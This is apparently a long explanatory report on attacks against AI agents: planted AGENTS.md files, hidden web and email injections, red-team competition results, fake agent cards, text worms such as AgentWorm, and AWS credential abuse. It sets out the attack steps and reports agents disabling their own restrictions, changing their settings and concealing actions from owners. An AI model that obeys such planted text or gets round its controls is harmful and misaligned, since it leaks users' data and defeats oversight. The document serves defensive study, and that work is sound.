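Like OpenClaw, coding tools such as Codex and Cursor take instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, but they look for it in whatever folder they start in. Claude Code reads a similar file, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA's security team had shown in the spring that a malicious package could plant such instructions for Codex, but in that case the attacker's code was already running on the machine.

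Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a planted file that the company found on a customer's computer in October. Its monitoring software stopped a coding agent that was about to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the instruction near the end.

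Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever demonstrated that a web page can save a file without a click and choose its name and contents. When BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed only a download notice, while Brave prompted the user first. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) stresses that this explains how an attacker could have delivered the file, not how it reached this customer.

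The attack succeeds only if someone then starts an agent in Downloads. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that about half of its customers do this. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone started there more than 1,300 times. These figures cover only Forever's customers.

Forever gave the attacker's original file to Codex in an isolated test machine. Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts. It added the attacker's command to its settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would run that command too. It also started a second copy of itself with the usual approvals and restrictions turned off. Most of these tests replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once.

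For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, with instructions to send the agent's model requests through a supposed company gateway that was really Forever's server. If Claude Code made the change, its requests went to that server along with the user's login token. Forever used a captured token to access Anthropic's real service as that user, taking over the account without any malware.

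Reports differ on how often this worked. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) and Marc David say Claude Code changed the setting, exposing the token, in about half of the tests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* gives the same fraction for running the attacker's commands. The two figures may describe the same tests, because a server that receives the agent's requests can send commands back in a later session. Every report that gives a figure for running commands within the same session puts it at about a fifth.

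OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. Forever Security itself wrote that they had nothing to patch, since the agents were working as designed. The agents were designed to read the file, but their makers could still require them to ask a person before changing their own settings or turning off their own restrictions. The results for Codex suggest that this would make a difference.

### Defences against infected files

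Trust prompts ask the user whether to trust a folder before the tool runs anything in it. VS Code never runs automatic tasks in an untrusted folder, and it asks again before running them in a trusted one. The worm's task could therefore run only if a developer had allowed it. Fogel points out that developers routinely trust their colleagues' repositories, which is reasonable unless someone has stolen a colleague's token. Automated build servers often have these prompts turned off.

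Claude Code also asks whether the user trusts a folder, according to the AI Now Institute. Once the user says yes, hooks in the folder run without asking again. Anthropic released three patches in six months for attacks that used settings files. Friendly Fire avoided the trust prompt because it used a README, which is not a settings file. Forever's test provides the best measurement of how well prompts work. In that test, Claude Code's approval requests and its own refusals stopped the settings change about half the time.

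Companies can go further and restrict Claude Code to hooks their administrators have approved. This would block the worm's hook even in a trusted folder, but not the VS Code task or persuasive text in a README.

On 8 July npm stopped running most install scripts by default, starting with version 12. The keyv wave came less than a month later, and its poisoned packages did not run during installation for developers who had the new version. The change did not protect people who opened an infected repository.

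Pinning a package to an exact version gives partial protection against new poisoned releases, because the project keeps using that version until someone changes it. Two days after the August attack, a request for the latest version of most affected packages still led to a poisoned one. Projects pinned to an earlier, clean version would have avoided it.

A list of known malicious packages helps against a package only after someone has added it. Sonar offers a tool that lets an agent check such a list before adding a package, but Carlsen-Phelan acknowledges that the agent has to follow the instruction to use it.

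Security teams also use language models to look for malicious code, and the worm contains text meant to defeat these scans. Tenable found the malware wrapped in requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, intended to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. StepSecurity found text intended to make a scanner declare the code clean. Tenable recommends treating a refusal as a warning sign and passing the file to a scanner that does not use a language model.

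A signature on a skill would identify the publisher but, like keyv's attestations, would not show that the contents were safe. Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher, reading every line and watching which outside servers the skill contacts. Watching the connections matters most for a skill like money-radar, whose content can change after review. ClawHub announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help screen its skills, too late for Unit 42 to test the screening in its study.

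The most direct way to find a planted hook is to check the settings files before a coding tool opens the folder. Tenable suggests storing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do, and stopping automated work if the hash no longer matches. This reveals an added hook however harmless it looks, as long as the file was clean when its hash was stored. Yassin and Rapoport advise checking every branch, since the August worm spread beyond the main one. These recommendations follow closely from how the worm works, but the companies making them report no trials of how many infections they would have prevented.

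A simpler defence against the AGENTS.md attack is to start agents only in a known project folder and never in Downloads. If an agent has already followed a planted file, the owner has to delete the file, undo any changes the agent made to settings, and replace any token it may have sent.

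## How can a web page or an email take control of an agent, and how often does it work?

The AGENTS.md attack used a file that coding agents look for and obey. Indirect prompt injection can also use content that the agent is only supposed to read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Contestants in a large competition used this method to hijack all 13 models they faced. There is still little evidence that criminals succeed with it.

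### From a web page to an action

Suppose an owner asks her AI assistant to find out when a campsite's office opens and put the time in her calendar. The campsite's manager wants more readers for his newsletter, so he has added a sentence to the campsite's web page, in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to save the newsletter's address in their owners' contacts and not to mention it.

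The harness downloads the page and adds its contents to the text that contains the owner's request. The white letters are ordinary characters in the page's code, so the model receives the manager's sentence along with the opening hours.

The model may treat the sentence as part of the page and ignore it. If it mistakes the sentence for an instruction from its owner, it outputs a request to save a contact. The harness checks only whether the agent is allowed to use the contacts tool. The agent is allowed to, so the harness saves the address.

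When the model then replies to the owner, the manager's request for silence is still in the text it works from, so it gives the opening time and leaves out the new contact. The log of tool calls does show the contact, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such logs are too long and complex for people to check in practice.

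An unwanted newsletter address does no damage, but a thief could use the same steps to steal private documents if the agent had a tool for sending them.

Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work without any input from the user. Calendar invitations are one route, because some calendars add them before the recipient has accepted, and an agent that summarises the week's meetings then reads whatever the sender wrote in the agenda.

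Attackers can also hide instructions without using white text. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 70% of the injections they identified on the web were in parts of a page that the browser never displays, such as comments in the code. Other attackers shrink the text to zero size, place it off the edge of the screen or use a script to assemble it after the page has loaded, when a security scanner may already have finished. These methods can work on agents that read a page's code. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss text that the browser doesn't display, so the attacker has to put the instructions somewhere visible, such as in an advertisement.

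### Early tests and repeated attempts

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. The agent has an ordinary task and comes across a planted instruction while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked without adaptation in simulated banking, travel and chat settings.

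The model is long out of use, so neither percentage describes a current agent. The jump is still relevant to later results, because a low success rate for old attacks may only mean that the model's maker has seen them before.

A language model's output varies from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work later. When CAISI repeated its attacks, the average success rate across five planted tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

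Probability theory gives a much higher figure if the attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.57, the chance of at least one success in two attempts would be 1 − 0.43² = 82%. The chance of all 25 attempts failing would be less than one in a billion, but CAISI's attackers still failed in a fifth of cases.

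One reason is that the average combines easy and hard tasks. If four of the five tasks succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, and the average would be 80%. Success rates for CAISI's real tasks also varied widely, though the tasks did not divide so neatly. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked, while getting it to carry out a long plan to steal files, delete the originals and send a ransom note rarely did.

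A model that reliably recognises a piece of text as a trick will probably still do so on the twenty-fifth attempt, so the formula can overstate the attacker's chances. It can also understate them, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can rewrite the text to give later attempts a better chance. Outside a laboratory, however, the attacker may not see what happened, and the agent's owner may notice repeated strange emails.

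### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and monitoring for AI agents, later ran a much larger test as a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, and published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

Each of the 41 scenarios began in the middle of a conversation. In one, a user had asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The contestant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful actions were always close to the agent's real task, which makes them harder to spot than an unrelated bank transfer.

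A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's reply, and the attack failed if the reply revealed what had happened. Seven scenarios used only the first check, although *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes concealment as a condition of every success.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest, with 0.5%. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Contestants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but on Opus 4.5 in only 13 of them.

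These rates would have been higher without the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attacks also passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed that check. An owner who reads the agent's replies might therefore notice many hijackings, though perhaps only after the damage is done.

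The success rate also varied by setting. Attacks worked in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% on agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled what the models saw in safety training. Some models did worse than these averages in particular settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, for example, rose to 16.2% when it operated a screen.

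More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a hard science test, but contestants' attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance to attack was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model's family predicted its resistance better, which suggests that the maker's training methods matter more than general ability.

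### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every competing model, and also on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part.

| Model | Success in the competition | Success of reused attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Did not take part | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning turned on | 4.8% | 30% |
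| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

The second set of rates is higher because every reused attack had already worked on at least one model, and contestants had written some of them for the model being tested. Attacks did not always work again on the model they had first hijacked, because the model's output varies.

Attacks carried over mainly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, which anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. A criminal can practise on a downloaded model for free and in private, but this evidence suggests that doing so would help little against the most resistant models. A working attack on one of those would be much more valuable. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants who saw a trick succeed on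 one model could adapt it for others, which may exaggerate how well attacks carry over.

One contestant wrote a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Fixing one model after each discovery would leave the others exposed.

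Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor against old attacks, but these are an easier test than new ones, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% showed. The competition has no rates for later generations of models. Later in 2026, Friendly Fire and the AGENTS.md attack hijacked agents running on some newer models, but through files in a folder rather than web pages or emails.

### What the competition's rates mean

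A contest of this kind is a good way to show that an attack is possible. Organisers can also use it to compare models under the same conditions, although the companies involved had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper, and its models had some of the lowest attack success rates. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, because the organisers hid the models' names from contestants and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

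Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, for several reasons. Contestants worked for prize money, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. All the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't know what the owner has asked for, and often doesn't know which tools the agent has. The organisers also had providers switch off the filters that screen a model's input and output.

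Attackers with more time could do better. The rules excluded attacks that build up over several exchanges, and successes kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end. The organisers also switched off the longer reasoning that many models write before they answer, except in three models. In the one direct comparison, the attack success rate against Kimi K2 was 30% with reasoning and 35% without it.

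Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is dangerous because an agent may read thousands of outside items a day. This argument is sound for an agent that strangers can attack again and again, such as one that answers a company's public mailbox. By the formula, 100 independent attempts at 0.5% would give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would give more than 99%. But *k* counts attacks, not items read, and most of the emails and pages that an agent reads contain no attack. The chance also varies by scenario. Nobody managed to hijack Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, while in others the chance was above the average.

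### Injections on the public web

To estimate how often agents encounter attacks, Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. They found about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the injections followed a few recurring templates.

At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about every 100 days. If each one had the 8.5% success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent would obey one every three years or so, and at 0.5% it would take more than 50 years. This calculation is very rough, because agents don't visit pages at random, few of these injections come from skilled attackers, and a search of the web misses emails written for a particular victim.

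Many of the injections are also not attacks. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for known injection phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the results were articles about prompt injection. Gemini sorted the remainder by purpose, and people checked its work. Some site owners were playing pranks, such as making assistants change their tone. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to leave the site alone, and one sent unwelcome agents to a page that never finishes loading.

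Site owners can have good reasons to put instructions for agents on their pages. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report with many examples of malicious text, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the instructions in them. A scanner that blocked every page containing instructions for agents would also block this report.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and those were simple. Some pages contained commands to delete the files on a reader's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may be only a few pages. The search also missed most social media, sites that require a login and any attack with unfamiliar wording.

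In December 2025 Unit 42 reported attacks with more serious aims. One page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The scammer had labelled each attempt in the code and varied the hiding method or wording, so that a filter would have to catch them all. Other sites tried to promote a fake betting page or sign the agent's owner up for a paid subscription. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

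Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a page fooling an advertisement checker in actual use. All of these searches find the planted text but not the agents that read it. A successful attack that also stopped the agent from mentioning it would be particularly hard to find.

### Tools for sale and researchers' attacks

Criminals have started to sell tools for hijacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which the trade press covered in August 2026, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Buyers don't need to know how to hide text in a document, so people without technical skills could start carrying out these attacks.

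Proofpoint, which sells email security, examined samples of what the tools produce. One was an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with a hidden order to send spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal's antivirus programs did not flag it because it contained no malware. But the seller had put the order in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint doubted it would work as intended. Another sample, a meeting invitation, contained instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions.

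Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says it had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale. It suggests that deceiving people still works well, so criminals have little reason to change their methods. Proofpoint admits this is speculation, but it fits the simple attempts that Google found. It also means that the small number of attacks so far is weak evidence that agents are hard to hijack.

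*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory.

The company Manifold Security described another attack, which affected Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Any other browser extension (add-on) could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

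In this attack, Claude carried out one of its own tasks for what appeared to be its user. No persuasive text was involved, so a model that resisted every injection in the competition would have been just as vulnerable. The attacker first needed the victim to install a malicious extension, whereas an injection can arrive in an email from a stranger.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese company that rents out servers and databases, admitted sending such instructions to its own customers' agents. Customers or their agents can manage what they rent by typing commands into the company's command-line tool. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX noticed that after about an hour of normal use, some requests no longer returned the expected data. They instead returned a block of English text addressed to the AI agent, according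 to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

The text was worded as a technical requirement for the connection. It called for the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, the agent and model in use, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer pointed out that his requests required none of this. He sent nothing, and there is no sign that any agent did. The company has not disclosed whether it received any data.

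He then checked whether someone had tampered with his tool or his connection. A separate program received the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool. This suggested that the text came from the company's servers, although the evidence came from one computer and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

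Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the prompts. It said the developer's agent had made requests so often that it triggered a rule against automated abuse. According to the company, the questions were meant to help separate suspicious traffic from normal use, and it would have used the answers only for security.

A cloud provider can slow down or refuse requests from abusive programs, and from customers' agents that look like them, without asking an agent for its owner's details. Asking is also a poor way to catch abusers, who can program their software to ignore the questions or lie. An obedient agent working for an honest customer is more likely to answer truthfully. The explanation is also incomplete, because the developer got the same text in response to a single request. The company may have flagged his account after his earlier hour of heavy use, but it has not confirmed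 this.

An agent would have had more reason to trust this text than one on a stranger's web page, because its owner had chosen the provider, the connection was secure, and the reply came through the official tool. The valid certificate proved who had sent the text, but an agent that obeyed it would still have given away information its owner never agreed to share. Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop sending prompts as countermeasures and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

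## Can one hijacked or fake agent take over others?

Agents also read messages from other agents. A travel assistant might ask an airline's agent for seats, and a company might divide one job among several of its own agents. In laboratory tests, an infected agent passed malicious instructions down a chain of up to five others. On Amazon's cloud, researchers used one public agent to reach all the others in the same account and region.

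### How agents find and trust each other

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, gives agents from different makers common rules for exchanging requests. Each agent has an agent card that lists its name, what it can do and the web address where it accepts requests. When an agent needs plane tickets, for example, its language model picks a card from a list, and the harness sends the request to the address on that card. The publisher writes the card, so its contents may be false unless someone has checked them.

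Agents also meet in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A chat service checks each account's login, but not whether the account's agent is following its owner or an attacker.

Some agents share a memory so that one can continue another's work. The memory store can check whether an agent has permission to write to it. An agent that later reads a false entry has little basis for rejecting it, because it looks like notes from the agents it works with.

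### Fake agent cards

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether a fake agent could get chosen for tasks through the wording of its card. They copied the card of an airline-ticket agent, changed the address and varied the copy's wording. GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model then chose a card for each of 106 flight bookings.

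Making the copy's name three times longer backfired because the models chose the shorter name about 97% of the time. Repeating the description three times led the models to choose the card with the longer description in about 90% of cases. They gave the remaining bookings to a general coordinating agent, so the original ticket agent got none.

When one description was positive and the other negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. This comparison is unrealistic because no honest company would describe its own agent negatively. But even when the two descriptions were similar in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. If the wording made no difference, each card would have received about half the bookings.

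The researchers put the fake card on the list themselves and recorded only which address the model chose. A criminal would first have to get a card onto the victim's list, which is harder if an administrator approves every entry. Newer models may also choose differently.

### Injections in groups of agents

Qiao and colleagues also tried prompt injections on groups of agents. In one test, three agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, shared a chat with a fourth participant who passed on a person's messages. One agent was given a secret. It revealed the secret in only one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it. Prompts meant to make the agents break simple rules, such as a ban on using numbers, succeeded in 0% to 40% of runs.

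In another test, which used A2A, a root agent handed out tasks to one agent that held a secret key and another that could read files. The researchers asked the root agent to have the agent with the key ignore confidentiality. This failed in all five runs when they asked once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated the request up to 15 times.

Falsely assuring the agents that a file contained nothing sensitive worked better than ordering them to ignore instructions. The order failed in all five attempts to get a protected system file. When the researchers simply asked for a settings file that can contain passwords, the agents handed it over in two of five runs. With the false assurance added, they handed it over in all five.

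These rates are weak evidence about current systems because they come from so few runs on such a small model. The requests in the A2A test also came from the user, so the test shows that a root agent may pass on a harmful request, but not that a hijacked agent can take control of its peers.

### Worms made of text

Morris II, demonstrated in 2024 and named after a 1988 internet worm, was the first worm shown to spread through AI assistants. It targeted email assistants that look up old messages when writing replies. A poisoned email contained instructions to repeat its own text, so an assistant that retrieved the email could copy the text into its reply and pass it to the recipient's assistant.

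Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran only on simplified assistants and lost its effect once those assistants stopped retrieving the poisoned email. Their own worm, AgentWorm, infects OpenClaw agents and stays in AGENTS.md, the agent's file of operating rules.

In one of the team's test logs, an infected agent called Alice welcomes a new agent, Bob, to a group chat and asks it to add some setup steps to its AGENTS.md. Bob's model treats this as a normal request and edits the file. The two additions make Bob run the attacker's task at the start of every session and send the setup steps to others in shared chats. When a third agent, Carol, joins and says hello, Bob sends Carol the same steps. This happens less than two minutes after Alice's welcome, and the attacker does nothing in between.

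The worm can also spread by sharing a link to a web page that contains the steps, or by recommending a malicious skill. The researchers gave it three kinds of task: collecting details about the computer, wasting computing power and paid model use, and fetching new orders from the attacker's website. Fetching new orders lets the attacker change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

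The team ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw software in a private network that imitated a group chat. An infected agent could make three attempts to persuade its target, each with up to eight exchanges. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm, ran the attacker's task after a restart and included the worm's message in a reply to an ordinary prompt. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials.

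The worm's success rate ranged from 40% for agents running on Kimi K2.5 to 84% for those on MiniMax M2.5, with GLM-5, Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. Repeated attempts raised the rate on DeepSeek from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three. The researchers tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the worm's success rate against the Claude models that best resisted injections in Gray Swan's competition is unknown.

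To see how far the worm could travel, the team ran 30 chains for each way of spreading and stopped each chain after five hops between agents.

| How the worm spreads | Success in the main trials | Success at each hop | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Recommended skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Instructions in a chat message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

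The rates per hop are higher than in the main trials, probably because the chains ran on MiniMax M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect. Chat messages spread the infection least effectively because each agent's model had to write out the instructions again. The wording became vaguer with each copy, and an order from a "coordinator" could turn into a suggestion from a peer. A web page or skill stays the same no matter how many agents pass it on.

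The high rate for skills needs some caution because the researchers had installed the skill packages before the trials. The trials therefore did not test whether ClawHub's scanners would have blocked the packages.

Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it. It was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that included this check. Some agents refused to run the attacker's task but still passed the worm on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers", and their owners would have even less reason to suspect an infection.

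Neither Morris II nor AgentWorm spread among real users' agents, and Zhang and colleagues describe no worm of this kind outside experiments. The Shai-Hulud worms did spread in the real world, but they copied themselves using ordinary code and did not need a model to pass them on.

### When a worm keeps growing

A worm keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it. Suppose each infected agent contacts five healthy ones and spreads the worm for only one round. If a tenth of the attempts succeed, 100 infected agents infect 50 others, which infect 25 more, and the outbreak dies out after about 200 infections, including the first 100. If 40% succeed, the rate for Kimi K2.5, the first 100 agents infect 200, which infect 400, and so on until no healthy agents are left.

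Cleaning infected agents can shrink an outbreak if agents have few contacts. Suppose each of 100 infected agents contacts one healthy agent per round and infects it 63% of the time, AgentWorm's average success rate. After one round, 163 agents carry the worm. If owners then clean half of them, about 82 remain, so the outbreak shrinks. With two contacts each, 226 agents carry the worm after one round and 113 remain after cleaning, so the outbreak grows.

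Zhang and colleagues applied a similar model to 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each with five contacts per round. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round, the infected share would settle at 95% to 97% of all agents, depending on the language model. If they cleaned half, it would settle at 37% to 58%.

*AgentWorm* estimates in one passage that agents running on MiniMax would reach saturation in about five rounds, and in another that it would take seven or eight. The second estimate is more plausible. Each infected agent infects 4.2 others per round, so the total multiplies by 5.2 each round, and one infected agent would become only about 3,800 after five rounds.

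A round has no fixed length in hours or days, and the model assumes that all agents are equally connected and equally easy to infect. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower, because the worm's messages would get lost in busy chats and people might notice an agent asking others to change their settings. But the model may underestimate the spread in one respect, because it uses the rate at which all three stages succeeded, and an agent can pass on the worm without running the attacker's task.

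### What stopped AgentWorm

Written warnings gave only partial protection. The researchers tested instructions that OpenClaw users had shared online, using four of the five models. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest instructions, which forbade the agent to change its own files at the request of a chat message, web page or skill, reduced it to 37%. When the strictest instructions failed, it was usually because the worm's steps were in the same file as the warning. Neither had priority over the other, so the model followed the more specific text.

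Blocking the shell commands that the attacker's tasks needed stopped those tasks completely but hardly affected the worm's spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool. Agents saved the worm in 75% of trials with the block and 79% without it.

Sandboxing stopped the worm in every trial. The agent's tools worked in a temporary, sealed-off copy of the system, and any changes to AGENTS.md disappeared when the session ended. Sandboxing would presumably also discard useful notes the agent wrote to its workspace, so an owner who wants the agent to remember things would need a safe way to save them.

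Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had sandboxing turned on. Most were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files in the full collection came from active installations, so this is a small sample of how people run OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues want sandboxing on by default. They also propose stricter checks on skills and separating chat messages from trusted instructions before they reach the model.

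Changes to the harness can slow a worm without stopping it. Hermes Agent, a similar assistant by Nous Research, scans new skills and loads their full text only when needed. Its scanner blocked the original attacks every time, but versions rewritten to avoid its rules got past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of trials. With the same language model, the skill attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 91%.

### AgentCorruption

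A hijacker can reach other agents without persuading them if the first agent's credentials already give access to them. Zenity Labs demonstrated this on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Zenity said the attack, which it named AgentCorruption, exploited a chain of flaws that let one prompt take over all AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a group of data centres in one geographic area).

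Amazon's AgentCore platform runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which should keep it separate from the others. Inside that machine, a metadata service gives the agent temporary credentials for using AWS. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Zenity built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In an ordinary chat, the researchers asked the agent to fetch those credentials and send them to their server, and it did. The credentials also worked from a computer outside the platform.

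AWS attaches permissions to a role, and anyone who holds the role's credentials can use those permissions. AgentCore's default role covered every agent in the region, not just the one that received it. The researchers could download other agents' code, read private conversations, use internal agents and retrieve keys to connected services. If the role had covered only the first agent, the damage would have been limited to that agent.

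The researchers also added entries to other agents' long-term memory, telling them to visit a web page before each answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but the false memories remain, and users keep talking to what seems to be their company's usual agent.

Zenity reported the metadata service problem to Amazon on 25 December 2025 and the default role problem on 12 January 2026. In February, Amazon switched new agents to a version of the service that requires an extra step before it releases credentials. This makes the theft harder, though an agent that can run shell commands may still be able to complete the step. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, Amazon had removed the role's permissions to use other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. Zenity published the attack on 8 October.

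Amazon disputes that this was a security flaw. A spokesperson called Zenity's finding "expected and documented behavior", Cornelißen reports. Amazon responded similarly in April, when Unit 42 found a problem with AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up new agents automatically. The toolkit also created roles with broad access to other agents. Amazon replied that these roles "should never be used in a production system", according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

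A customer who follows that advice and writes a narrow role is much safer. But a default that is unsafe for real use is still a poor choice, because customers can easily leave it in place when a test becomes a working service. Amazon's later restrictions suggest that the agents did not need all that access.

The problem also affects Google's AI platform. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers with a single editing permission there could create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. This attacker needs some access to the project first, whereas the attacker in Zenity's case only had to chat with a public agent.

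### Signed cards and messages

A2A lets publishers sign agent cards. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has changed it since. If the harness knows an airline's public key, it can reject a copied card with a different address before the model sees it. But a scammer can also publish a validly signed card under a new name and fill it with praise, and Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that a model might choose it.

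Agents can sign their messages, as automated programs can sign their requests to websites. Signing stops a stranger from posing as a colleague's agent. The signature should cover the recipient and the time as well as the text, so that an attacker can't copy an old message and send it again.

Signing messages does not stop an attacker who has hijacked a colleague's agent, because the agent's harness signs the attacker's instructions with the correct key. Bob would have accepted a signed message from Alice, since it really came from her agent. In AgentCorruption, the credentials that Amazon's systems checked were also genuine. A recipient also needs limits on what even a known agent may ask it to do, such as a rule in the harness that no message from another agent can change AGENTS.md. Signatures are still useful after an infection, because they help investigators trace which agent sent the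 worm and let other owners block that agent.

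## How do bots pose as AI agents on the web?

AI companies' crawlers usually include their names in the user agent string. Many websites use the name to decide whether to let a crawler in, although anyone can forge it. In 2026, security companies recorded bots that searched for passwords and tried stolen logins under the names of well-known AI products. Some real agents, however, look like people using an ordinary browser.

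### Why a false name helps

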